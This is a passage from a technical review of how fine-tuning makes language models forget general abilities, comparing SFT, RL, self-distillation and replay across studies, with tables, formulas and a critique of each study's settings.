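Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar contrast in a larger model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 maths problems. For SFT they used correct solutions from Qwen3-32B, written with or without long reasoning. For RL they used only the final answers.

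| Model | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 32.3 | 45.2 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The four scores in the paper average 51.0, although the paper prints 60.0. SFT on maths raised the scores on science and planning questions, but lowered them by about 3 points on medical questions and by 6 to 8 points on coding. The largest losses were on the non-reasoning tasks, which included conversation and following instructions.

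Some of those losses probably reflect the form of the answers. In HaluEval, the model has to judge whether a text contains invented information, answering yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT model with long reasoning scored 2.3%, which suggests that it often failed to give a plain yes or no. When asked to write a resignation email, it filled its output with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". It had learned this style of reasoning from the larger model's solutions and used it even on tasks that didn't need it.

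Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 public reasoning models and found that maths gains transferred to other tasks more reliably in the RL-tuned ones. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence. But in that experiment too, the source of the answers isn't the only difference between the two methods, because RL also uses a reward and learns from failures.

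### Self-distillation fine-tuning

RL needs a way to score answers, and many developers have only a set of demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way to train on-policy with these, called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It relies on the fact that a model can often do a task much better when its prompt contains a worked example. Training works as follows:

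1. The model answers a training prompt without seeing the demonstration.
2. A copy of the model receives the same prompt and the demonstration, with an instruction to answer in its own way. It does not write an answer. At each point in the model's answer, it calculates how likely each possible next token is.
3. A training step moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.
4. The copy's weights move slightly towards the model's, typically by 1% to 5% of the difference, and the process repeats with new prompts.

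The loss is

$$L(\theta) = E_{\hat y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c, \hat y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's own answer, $c$ is the demonstration, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the model and the copy. The paper's main formula has the two distributions the other way round, but Shenfeld and colleagues report that this version worked best in practice.

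In the contract-law example, the model has written "Something" and gives "exchanged", "thoughtful" and "kind" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose the copy, with the demonstration in its prompt, gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The slope for each word's score is the difference between its two probabilities, so training raises the score for "exchanged" in proportion to 0.5 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. Ordinary SFT would push the scores in the same directions, but in proportion to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. If the model then writes "thoughtful" anyway, the next comparison is made after that word, so the model is also trained to continue after its own mistakes.

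The method works only if the copy is good at the task and still close to the base model. On tool use, Qwen2.5 7B solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and all of them when given the relevant one. The copy's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT.

The table gives gains on the new task and average losses on six general tests, in points, calculated from the scores in the paper.

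| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 34.1 | 12.1 | 38.1 | 1.0 |
| Tool use | 20.3 | 9.5 | 27.7 | 0.1 |
| Medicine | 5.4 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

Models trained with SDFT learned more and forgot almost nothing. But Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings only by its score on the new task, and choosing this way can mean picking an SFT model with a large and avoidable loss on other tasks.

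SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computing as SFT and four times as long. The trained model sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", which made sense only for the copy of the model that had a text in its prompt. SDFT also had trouble teaching a model a very different way of answering, such as writing out its reasoning for the first time.

### The reply: tune both methods for retention

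In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues compared SFT and SDFT on Qwen2.5 7B, this time choosing the settings for both by joint utility (gain minus loss).

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT and SDFT are within a point of each other in gain minus loss on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT is 7.9 points ahead on the bar exam. Most of its advantage in retention there comes from maths and coding. Maths fell by 19 points after SFT and by only 2 after SDFT, but instruction following fell by about 23 points with either method. On-policy training evidently protects some abilities much better than others.

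The 14-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern. When trained for the bar exam with SDFT, it gained 24.6 points on the exam and lost 3.0 elsewhere. With SFT, it gained 19.9 and lost 5.3. SFT was again competitive on the other two tasks.

The results are similar when the allowed loss is limited. With a limit of 2 points, neither method improved bar exam scores much. With a limit of 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the exam and SFT gained 7.3. On chemistry and tool use, the two methods performed almost equally with the 3-point limit.

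Joshi and colleagues also revisited an experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues had trained one model on several tasks in turn. With SFT at a learning rate of 5e-5, the model learned chemistry and then lost it while learning tool use, as in the original. When they lowered the learning rate to 1e-5 and the batch size from 32 to 16 for the tool-use stage only, the SFT model kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as the SDFT model did.

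Joshi and colleagues report that Shenfeld and colleagues, answering questions about their experiments, gave the learning rate for the sequential training and confirmed the direction of the KL divergence in their code. These answers helped make the comparison faithful, but they don't address whether the settings for SFT should have been chosen better.

The reply is less decisive against RL. Joshi and colleagues found gentler SFT settings for the models in *Retaining by Doing*, and these compare with GRPO as follows.

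| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

GRPO still has the better total in three of the four cases, by between half a point and five points. But SFT now loses less than 4 points, compared with 21 to 33 under the harsher settings. GRPO trained at a learning rate of 5e-6 in these reruns, while the harsher SFT runs used 5e-5 or 1e-4. Much of the apparent effect of on-policy data probably came from the learning rate.

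### What survives of the claim

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) separated these factors more cleanly. It trained smaller models to imitate stronger ones and independently varied which model wrote the answers, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. How much the models forgot depended mainly on the learning rate. Training on their own answers did help the models generalise to harder Countdown puzzles, but that is a separate benefit from reducing forgetting.

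*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) also found that on-policy training preserved general ability better, though by a smaller margin. Qwen2.5 7B lost about 6.6 points on general tests after off-policy training on chemistry and 4.5 after on-policy training. A hybrid that let the copy write some of the tokens lost only 1.4, so the most strictly on-policy method did not retain the most. With Qwen3-4B, all the methods kept the average score close to the base model's.

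Self-distillation has some theoretical support. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) analyses a simplified model of reasoning in which self-distillation changes only a few steps, while SFT displaces old correct solutions that conflict with the new task. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) calls on-policy self-distillation a "powerful yet fragile training signal" and finds that it does not automatically retain as much earlier ability as RL. RL scores each answer only as a whole, whereas self-distillation gives feedback on every token.

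The results of *RL's Razor* still conflict with those of Joshi and colleagues. *RL's Razor* reports substantial forgetting when Qwen2.5 7B reached high chemistry scores through SFT. Joshi and colleagues lost only 1.4 points when training on the same task, using a learning rate, batch size and number of epochs that the *RL's Razor* search also covered. *RL's Razor* compared the best trade-offs from that broad search, so a poor choice of settings does not easily explain its results. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the full loss that *RL's Razor* reported for SFT, even when they chose settings only for performance on the new task, and they do not know why.

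The strong claim that SFT forgets badly because other people wrote the answers no longer looks right. SDFT does tolerate poor settings better than SFT. On all three tasks, the range of learning rates between mild and catastrophic forgetting was wider, and the losses beyond that range were less severe. But choosing settings by the chemistry score alone still raised SDFT's loss from 3.2 to 6.4 points.

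On-policy training also has a clear advantage when the demonstrations leave out something the model already does well. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical answers without reasoning. SFT shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its medical accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT shortened them by only 9% and raised accuracy to 43.7%. Choosing settings by the new task alone cannot explain this difference, because SFT did badly on the new task itself.

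A developer with complete demonstrations will usually use less computing by first trying SFT with a few different settings. Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes 1.9 times as much computing to train, so their four-run search for a good SFT setting takes about as much as two SDFT runs. SDFT is worth the extra computing if every SFT setting that teaches the model the task well also makes it too much worse at other tasks, as happened with the bar exam.

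## How the strength of the base model changes the loss

With the best settings that Joshi and colleagues found for the bar exam, SFT lowered Qwen2.5 7B's performance on other tasks by almost 10 points, but lowered the 14B version's by only about 5. Stronger models do not always lose less, though, so the problem may not fade as base models improve. Some studies have found larger losses in larger models, and long pretraining, which also makes a model stronger, can make it easier to damage.

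### What makes a base model strong

A base model can be strong in that it has many parameters, was pretrained for a long time, or scores well on the general suite or the domain task. These properties usually occur together, but they affect the alignment tax differently.

The base model's score on the general suite limits how much it can lose. On a four-option test, a model that has forgotten everything still gets about 25% by guessing, so a base model that scores 50% can lose at most about 25 points, and one that scores 90% can lose at most about 65. The formula for the ceiling on forgetting rescales these limits to 33 and 87 points.

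This makes it hard to compare models. Suppose both of these models lose 10 points. The weaker one has lost 40% of its score above chance, and the stronger one 15%. If training reduced both models to chance, the stronger one would lose far more points, but only because it started higher.

A base model's score on the domain task limits how much it can gain from fine-tuning. A model that already answers 95% of legal questions correctly can gain at most 5 percentage points from legal training, however much it loses on other tasks. The number of parameters and the length of pretraining affect the tax less directly, by changing how easily new training disrupts the model's existing abilities.

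### Do larger models forget more?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOMZ, an early instruction-tuned model, on five tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying sympathetically in a conversation, writing questions, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. The table shows percentage scores before fine-tuning and after all five tasks. The knowledge test, MMLU, and the reading test, RACE, both have four options per question.

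| BLOOMZ model | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after | Reading, before | Reading, after | Share of above-chance reading score lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 | 36.8 | 27.3 | 81% |
| 1.7B | 28.7 | 24.5 | 42.7 | 30.1 | 71% |
| 3B | 30.0 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 31.4 | 73% |
| 7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 | 48.8 | 33.1 | 66% |

The knowledge score fell by 3.4 points in the smallest model and 7.5 in the largest, but all four models ended within about a point of 25%, the score expected from guessing. Training had destroyed nearly all the knowledge the test could detect at every size, so the largest model lost the most because it started with the most. Luo and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

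The reading scores are more informative because they stayed above chance. The larger models again lost more points, but the smallest model lost the largest share of its above-chance score and the largest model lost the smallest share. On six reasoning tests, where guessing would average about 37%, the models lost 50%, 29%, 47% and 44% of their above-chance scores, in order of size, with no clear trend. The largest model finished with the highest score in all three groups of tests. So the data don't show that large models are more fragile, and a developer who had to train a model this way would still do best with the largest one.

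Models with similar starting scores can lose different amounts. Luo and colleagues gave the same training to LLaMA 7B and to Alpaca 7B, its instruction-tuned version. LLaMA's reading score fell from 41.4% to 27.6%, while Alpaca's fell only from 44.5% to 37.6%. They conclude that broad instruction tuning can protect a model during later fine-tuning. Their other pair of models doesn't support this. BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, lost more than BLOOM did, even when each loss is measured as a share of that model's above-chance reading score.

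In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen models with LoRA on the same five kinds of task. They too found more forgetting in larger models, although the added matrices had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model. Larger Qwen models also start with higher scores, which leaves more room for a drop and may again explain some of this trend.

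### Evidence that larger models forget less

Several other studies suggest the opposite. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot slightly less in most kinds of training they examined, even though they normally had more to forget. Across the Qwen2.5-Coder models, for example, forgetting differed by less than 2 points. For models trained on large amounts of reasoning data, size did not reliably predict forgetting.

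Among models trained on small sets of reasoning examples, the larger ones forgot less but also tended to gain less, so less forgetting does not necessarily mean a lower tax. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the larger models gained less because they had less to learn from the even stronger model that wrote their training answers. They also tested finished public models, whose developers may have used different settings for different sizes.

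*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that larger models consistently forgot less when they were fine-tuned to translate between some pairs of languages and then tested on other pairs. Qwen2.5 7B forgot substantially less than Qwen2.5 0.5B on every pair.

*CapTrack* trained seven models with the same settings and found no consistent effect of size. Smaller models did worse at citing the right source, solving maths problems, keeping to an output format and covering the expected content, but there was no clear trend for coding, reasoning, other languages or following instructions. The model family often mattered more than size. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model also has a different design, in which only part of the network processes each token, so its results do not isolate the effect of size.

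Joshi and colleagues reached the same main conclusion at 14 billion parameters as at 7 billion. After training for the bar exam, the larger model lost less on other tasks but gained somewhat less on the exam.

Findings about the effect of model size may conflict largely because some training was harsher. When Joshi and colleagues trained two Llama models on MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter model lost more than the 1-billion-parameter one with harsher settings, but did better than it with gentler ones. Training that wipes out most of an ability takes more points from the model that started higher, while gentle training seems to disturb the larger model less. On this view, the BLOOMZ result reflects very harsh training and should not worry a developer who has found gentler settings.

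Forgetting may also peak at a certain model size. In a small regression experiment in *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), forgetting increased with network size until the number of parameters roughly matched the complexity of the task, then decreased. If language models behaved the same way, two studies of different size ranges could correctly find opposite trends. However, a toy experiment is weak evidence for this, and the ceiling on forgetting already explains the BLOOMZ result.

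### Why the result from human-feedback training may not carry over

The most encouraging finding on size comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which studied the kind of training that Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 after SFT. It found that small models suffered a severe alignment tax on a wide range of tests, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and equally well when it did. The same training also improved the programming ability of models already fine-tuned on code.

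Domain SFT probably doesn't work the same way. The large models gained only when they had no examples to follow, which suggests that the training mainly helped them understand what they were being asked to do. An instruction-tuned base model already has this ability, so domain SFT can improve it only slightly and may weaken it. Human-feedback training also covers many kinds of request and uses the model's own answers, whereas domain data are much narrower and usually contain answers written by someone else.

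The large losses in *CapTrack* and in Tang and colleagues' public maths and coding models confirm that size alone does not protect a model during SFT, since many of those models had nearly 13 billion parameters or more.

### Models with fewer than a billion parameters

Very small models can run on a phone, but they may have little spare capacity for new tasks. In *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, Nair and Tao (2026) trained five models on 10,000 school maths problems from the OrcaMath dataset. They used a learning rate of 2e-5 for full fine-tuning and 2e-4 for LoRA. The table shows scores in per cent on OrcaMath and on the harder MATH benchmark.

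| Model | OrcaMath, base | OrcaMath, full | OrcaMath, LoRA | MATH, base | MATH, full | MATH, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 135M | 6.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 11.5 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 25.0 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 22.5 | 26.0 |
| OLMo 1B | 7.0 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 18.5 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 11.2 |

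Nair and Tao conclude that full fine-tuning harms models with fewer than 300 million parameters and that developers should avoid it below 500 million. The two smallest models got worse at the task they were trained on. But the 135-million-parameter model started at 6% and did not improve with LoRA either, so it may have been too weak to learn the task.

Nair and Tao's most dramatic claim is based on very few questions. Qwen's accuracy on SVAMP, a set of reworded arithmetic problems, fell from 2.33% to zero after full fine-tuning, which they call an alignment collapse. Qwen's SVAMP scores are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, as they would be on a test of 300 questions. If the test was that size, Qwen went from seven correct answers to none. The scores for the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 and for Gemma don't fit a 300-question test, so those two models may have been tested on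 different questions. This makes the supposed threshold between small and large models less convincing.

Of the three smallest models, only Qwen started with scores high enough to reveal much forgetting. Its MATH score fell by 1.7 points with full fine-tuning and rose by 1.7 with LoRA, while its GSM8K score rose by about 3 points or more with both. This is modest evidence for using LoRA on very small models, though a search over learning rates might have narrowed the gap between the two methods. Every test was a maths test, so the results don't show whether the models got worse at other subjects.

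### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

More pretraining normally makes a base model better. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether this advantage remains after fine-tuning. They took published checkpoints from different stages of the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, and chose its learning rate by how well the model learned the new task.

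Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens was better than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower than the other on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as a model pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The differences are small, but the extra 700 billion tokens of pretraining had made the fine-tuned model worse.

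The public checkpoints came from a single pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens. Work by Rofin and colleagues suggests that both could matter. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

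The longer-trained models were still more fragile. When the researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the damage to the models' predictions of web text grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate on maths, code or question answering. At first, the base model improved faster than its fragility grew, so more pretraining still helped. Beyond some point, the added fragility outweighed the improvement, and more pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse. That point came earlier at higher learning rates.

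A simple model shows how this can happen. Springer and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its training data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning the $n$-th feature, of strength $\sigma_n$, removes an error of $\sigma_n^2$. But noise of variance $\gamma^2$ in the weights then disturbs this feature too, which adds an error of $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$, where $d$ is the width of the network. In the ideal case, the loss after adding noise therefore changes by

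$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2 = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2 = 1$. Learning a feature of strength 3 then lowers the loss by 6, but learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Long pretraining eventually reaches features so weak that learning them lowers the loss by less than later damage to them raises it. A larger disturbance, such as fine-tuning at a high learning rate, makes this happen earlier in pretraining.

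A lower learning rate can help here too, but Springer and colleagues found that it did not always solve the problem. They fine-tuned their 30-million-parameter models on six datasets, choosing the learning rate that worked best on each new task. With enough pretraining, the models still got worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets, and worse at the new task on two. Joshi and colleagues advise against choosing a rate by the new task alone. Lower rates would probably have avoided some of the loss on web text, but they would also have limited how much the models learned.

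How far this applies to larger models is unclear. Springer and colleagues did not find catastrophic overtraining in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, but those were trained on at most 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. The effect in OLMo-1B appeared beyond roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter. If this ratio determines when the problem begins, which nobody has shown, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach that point at around 17 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, is not far below that.

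Small models with very long pretraining are probably most at risk. Developers often build them because they are cheap to run, and a high score for their size can hide how easily fine-tuning damages them.

### Familiar material lasts longer

The content of the pretraining data, as well as its amount, affects what a model later forgets. In one series of experiments in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, then trained it on texts about music, and finally fine-tuned it on chemistry. They varied how much of the music data they also mixed into pretraining.

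Just before the chemistry stage, all the models predicted music texts about equally well. Afterward, the models that had seen more of the music data during pretraining predicted them better. A developer could not have seen this difference by testing the models before fine-tuning. Two base models with the same score can therefore have different alignment taxes, depending on when they learned the material.

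Feng and colleagues kept the total number of music tokens the same and moved some of them into pretraining. This made the model worse at music before the chemistry stage but better at it afterwards, so the result was not simply due to seeing more music data. Models with a billion parameters mostly showed the same benefit. One exception was FLAN, a set of instruction data. Early exposure to it did not noticeably improve the trade-off between remembering the instructions and learning the next task, but early exposure to the more modern Tulu 3 did.

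They also looked for the effect in OLMo 2 7B, a public model whose pretraining they could not change. They fine-tuned its instruction-tuned version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured the rise in loss on each of 50,000 examples from its earlier instruction tuning. They estimated roughly how familiar each example was by how well the original pretrained model had predicted its answer. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, the loss rose about four times as much on unfamiliar examples as on familiar ones.

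This fourfold difference is a correlation, and familiar examples may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways that make them easier to retain, although the trend also held within individual sources of data. The figure measures the rise in prediction loss, so the model did not necessarily get a quarter as many familiar questions wrong. The experiments with smaller models are better evidence that early exposure itself causes the difference.

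Feng and colleagues explain the result with another two-layer linear network. A model first trained on music after pretraining learns it by changing features that it also uses for other subjects, and chemistry training can then overwrite those changes. If the pretraining data include music, the model can form separate features for it. Chemistry texts do not activate these features, so chemistry training does not change them.

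This is compatible with the finding that long pretraining makes a model more fragile, because a model can become more sensitive overall and still retain familiar material better than unfamiliar material. It may also help explain why fine-tuning often harms instruction following more than factual knowledge. Models learn most facts during pretraining, but learn much of their assistant behavior later, from much less data.

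### When the domain gain is too small

A strong base model may also have little to gain from fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues chose tasks on which their base models had plenty of room to improve, because a method that teaches a model very little can seem to protect its other abilities. This makes the comparison of methods fair, but their large gains are weak evidence of how much a model that is already good at the domain task would improve.

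In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) gave the same training to a weak model, Qwen3 0.6B, and a stronger one, Qwen3.5 4B. The models learned to choose from a list of options, such as which of 77 categories fits a bank customer's message. One training set contained only tasks of this kind, and another added reasoning problems and long documents. The training penalised changes to the base model's other predictions. The table shows the base scores in per cent and the changes in points.

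| Model and training data | Bank messages | Mixed decisions | MMLU | General tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, base model | 69.0 | 81.4 | 77.1 | 67.3 |
| 4B, sorting only | +7.7 | −6.5 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| 4B, wider data | +6.2 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| 0.6B, base model | 22.2 | 56.7 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| 0.6B, sorting only | +41.8 | −3.0 | −1.6 | −2.2 |
| 0.6B, wider data | +38.3 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +0.2 |

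The weak model gained five to six times as much on the bank messages as the strong one. After training on sorting only, the strong model also lost more on JevBench, a test of 231 mixed decisions, getting 15 fewer questions right. With wider data it lost only three questions, which could easily be chance. The two models come from different generations of Qwen, so the comparison shows the effect of strength in general, not size alone.

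Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how people will use the model. Suppose that a share $q$ of their questions belongs to the domain, that fine-tuning gains $G$ points there and that it costs $T$ points on everything else. The average score then rises only if

$$qG > (1-q)\,T, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{T}{G+T}$$

If the mixed decisions are representative of all the other questions the model gets, training on sorting improves the weak model overall only when at least 7% of questions are bank messages, and the strong model only when at least 46% are. Using the average of the general tests instead would change the result, because the strong model lost nothing on them. A developer therefore needs general tests that resemble the model's real work outside the domain.

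By the same rule, the case for fine-tuning weakens quickly as the base model improves. The model that already answers 95% of legal questions correctly can gain at most 5 points on them. If it loses 5 points elsewhere, fine-tuning can improve its overall accuracy only if legal questions make up more than half of its work. If it loses 1 point, the threshold is about 17%.

The gain is sometimes close to zero. In *CapTrack*, legal training left the largest Qwen model's LegalBench score almost unchanged and made the model much worse in other languages. Judged by these tests, the training was not worth doing. A law firm might still want it for something LegalBench doesn't measure, such as a house style for contracts, but would need a separate test to show that the model had learned it.

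Strong models can also improve without any change to their weights. Li and Wagle let the original 4-billion-parameter model reason for up to 4,096 tokens before choosing an option, and its score on the mixed decisions rose from 81.4% to 94.8%. Their best fine-tuned version without reasoning, trained with LoRA, reached 84.0%. Reasoning makes each answer slower and more expensive, so fine-tuning may still suit a company that sorts millions of messages a day. For harder and less frequent questions, a developer with a capable base model has good reason to try reasoning before fine-tuning.

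## How the mix of training data changes the loss

The usual way to limit forgetting is replay, which means mixing general or earlier training data into the domain data. In some experiments a tiny amount was enough. But much depends on which general examples the developer adds, and models have still forgotten a lot when half of their training data was general.

### How replay works

If a share $p$ of the training examples is general and the rest come from the domain, training reduces the weighted loss

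$$L_{mix} = (1-p)\,L_{domain} + p\,L_{general}$$

In ordinary domain SFT, the share of general examples, $p$, is zero, so the loss does not penalize a change to the weights that ruins general answers. With replay, such a change raises the loss, and gradients from the general examples push the weights back. This push is weak at first, because the base model already predicts familiar text about as well as it can. It grows as domain training moves the weights away from their starting values.

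A model with a single weight $w$, which starts at 0, shows why a small share can be enough. Suppose the domain loss is $(w-1)^2$ and the general loss is $cw^2$. Domain examples then pull $w$ towards 1, general examples pull it back towards 0, and training settles at

$$w = \frac{1-p}{1-p+cp}$$

With 1% replay and $c = 1$, $w$ ends at 0.99, so replay does almost nothing. With $c = 100$, $w$ ends at about 0.5, and replay lowers the general loss from 100 to 25 while raising the domain loss from zero to only 0.25. A little replay therefore prevents most of the damage when the damage comes from weights that matter much more to general text than to the domain. If both depend equally on the same weights, protecting general ability requires a larger share of replay and gives up more of the domain gain.

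### One per cent of pretraining text

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much replay is needed. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal texts and maths problems. They varied the amount of domain text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining text from zero to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. From each run they took the checkpoint that best predicted unseen domain text. The model's loss on pretraining text at that point closely followed the formula

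$$L_{pt} = L_{pt}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{((1+Bp)N)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $L_{pt}^0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of domain tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain. More domain text leads to more forgetting because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit. Larger models forget less, and replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model $1+Bp$ times larger.

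For scientific papers, $B$ is 544, so 1% replay reduces the middle term as much as making the model 6.4 times larger would, a cut of 75%. The cut is 96% for maths problems, which differ greatly from the pretraining text, and 51% for Wikipedia, which resembles it and causes less forgetting even without replay. Bethune and colleagues conclude that, as a rule of thumb, 1% replay is enough.

Replay has a larger absolute benefit for the smallest model than for the largest. With 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.68 for the smallest model without replay and 0.22 with 1% replay. For the largest model, the rise is only 0.11 without replay and 0.07 with it. Most of that 0.07 is $E$, which replay does not reduce. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate. Pretraining ends at a very low rate, and raising it again undoes some of the benefit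 of lowering it, even if the model trains only on pretraining text. The choice of learning rate therefore still matters with replay.

The formula also predicted the losses of the two largest models from those of the smaller ones, with an average error of 0.83%. At a loss of 3, that would be an error of about 0.025, which is small compared with a rise of 0.68 but more than a third of a rise of 0.07.

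With one per cent pretraining text in the mix, the model in one run had seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens by its best checkpoint. A small pool of replay text worked in short fine-tuning runs, but in long runs the smallest model saw the same text so often that it overfitted to it and forgot more of the rest of the pretraining data.

The main limitation is that Bethune and colleagues used small models with pretraining only and measured forgetting as prediction loss. An assistant could stop keeping to a word limit and still predict web text well, so the 1% rule may not protect the abilities that domain SFT harms most.

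### When the original data are unavailable

Most developers can't replay pretraining data, because the companies that make the models rarely publish it. Marek and colleagues let the model generate the replay text instead. They keep a frozen copy of the base model, sample text from it and train on

$$L_{total} = L_{domain} + \lambda L_{replay}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the replay. They tried two versions of the second term. One treats the generated text as a target to reproduce, as in SFT. The other is the KL divergence between the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token and the fine-tuned model's. On text that the base model wrote, the two push the weights the same way on average, but the KL version is less noisy because it uses the probabilities of all possible tokens and not just the one in the text.

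In a 205-million-parameter model fine-tuned on maths text, the KL version prevented the most forgetting, and text the model generated itself worked as well as real pretraining data. The version that reproduces the text was only slightly worse.

Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. When they prompted this model with only the token that marks the start of a text, it produced what looked like web pages, research papers and computer code, even though it was an instruction-tuned assistant. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated the loss on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

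The same penalty worked equally well on public pretraining data from a different model, OLMo 3. But training Llama to reproduce the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the text was new to Llama and learning it was a second fine-tuning task. In the one-weight example, the general loss would no longer be lowest at $w = 0$, and replay would pull the weight toward the new minimum. A KL penalty avoids this because it is zero for the base model on any text.

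The choice of text for the comparison matters too. Marek and colleagues penalised changes outside the domain, where the losses occur. Ouyang and colleagues penalised drift, and Chen and colleagues trained a model on its own old answers, but both used only the kinds of prompt used in training, which may be why neither method prevented forgetting.

Replay also let the small models train at a high learning rate without much forgetting, which saved a lot of time, but it could not make up for a lack of capacity. A model with 6 million parameters could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English if it had been pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, but not if it had been pretrained on 17,000, however strong the penalty.

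These results are promising, but only the Llama experiment used a model with a billion parameters, and it measured forgetting with multiple-choice tests, which often show the least forgetting. The replay text consisted of documents, not conversations, so it may protect a model's knowledge much better than its habits as an assistant.

### Why general data can fail to help

In *CapTrack*, half of the data used for legal fine-tuning was general, 50 times the share in the 1% rule, but Llama's instruction-following score still fell by 13.5%. When the researchers removed the general data in tests on models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters, some abilities held up better and others worse, so including it had no consistent benefit.

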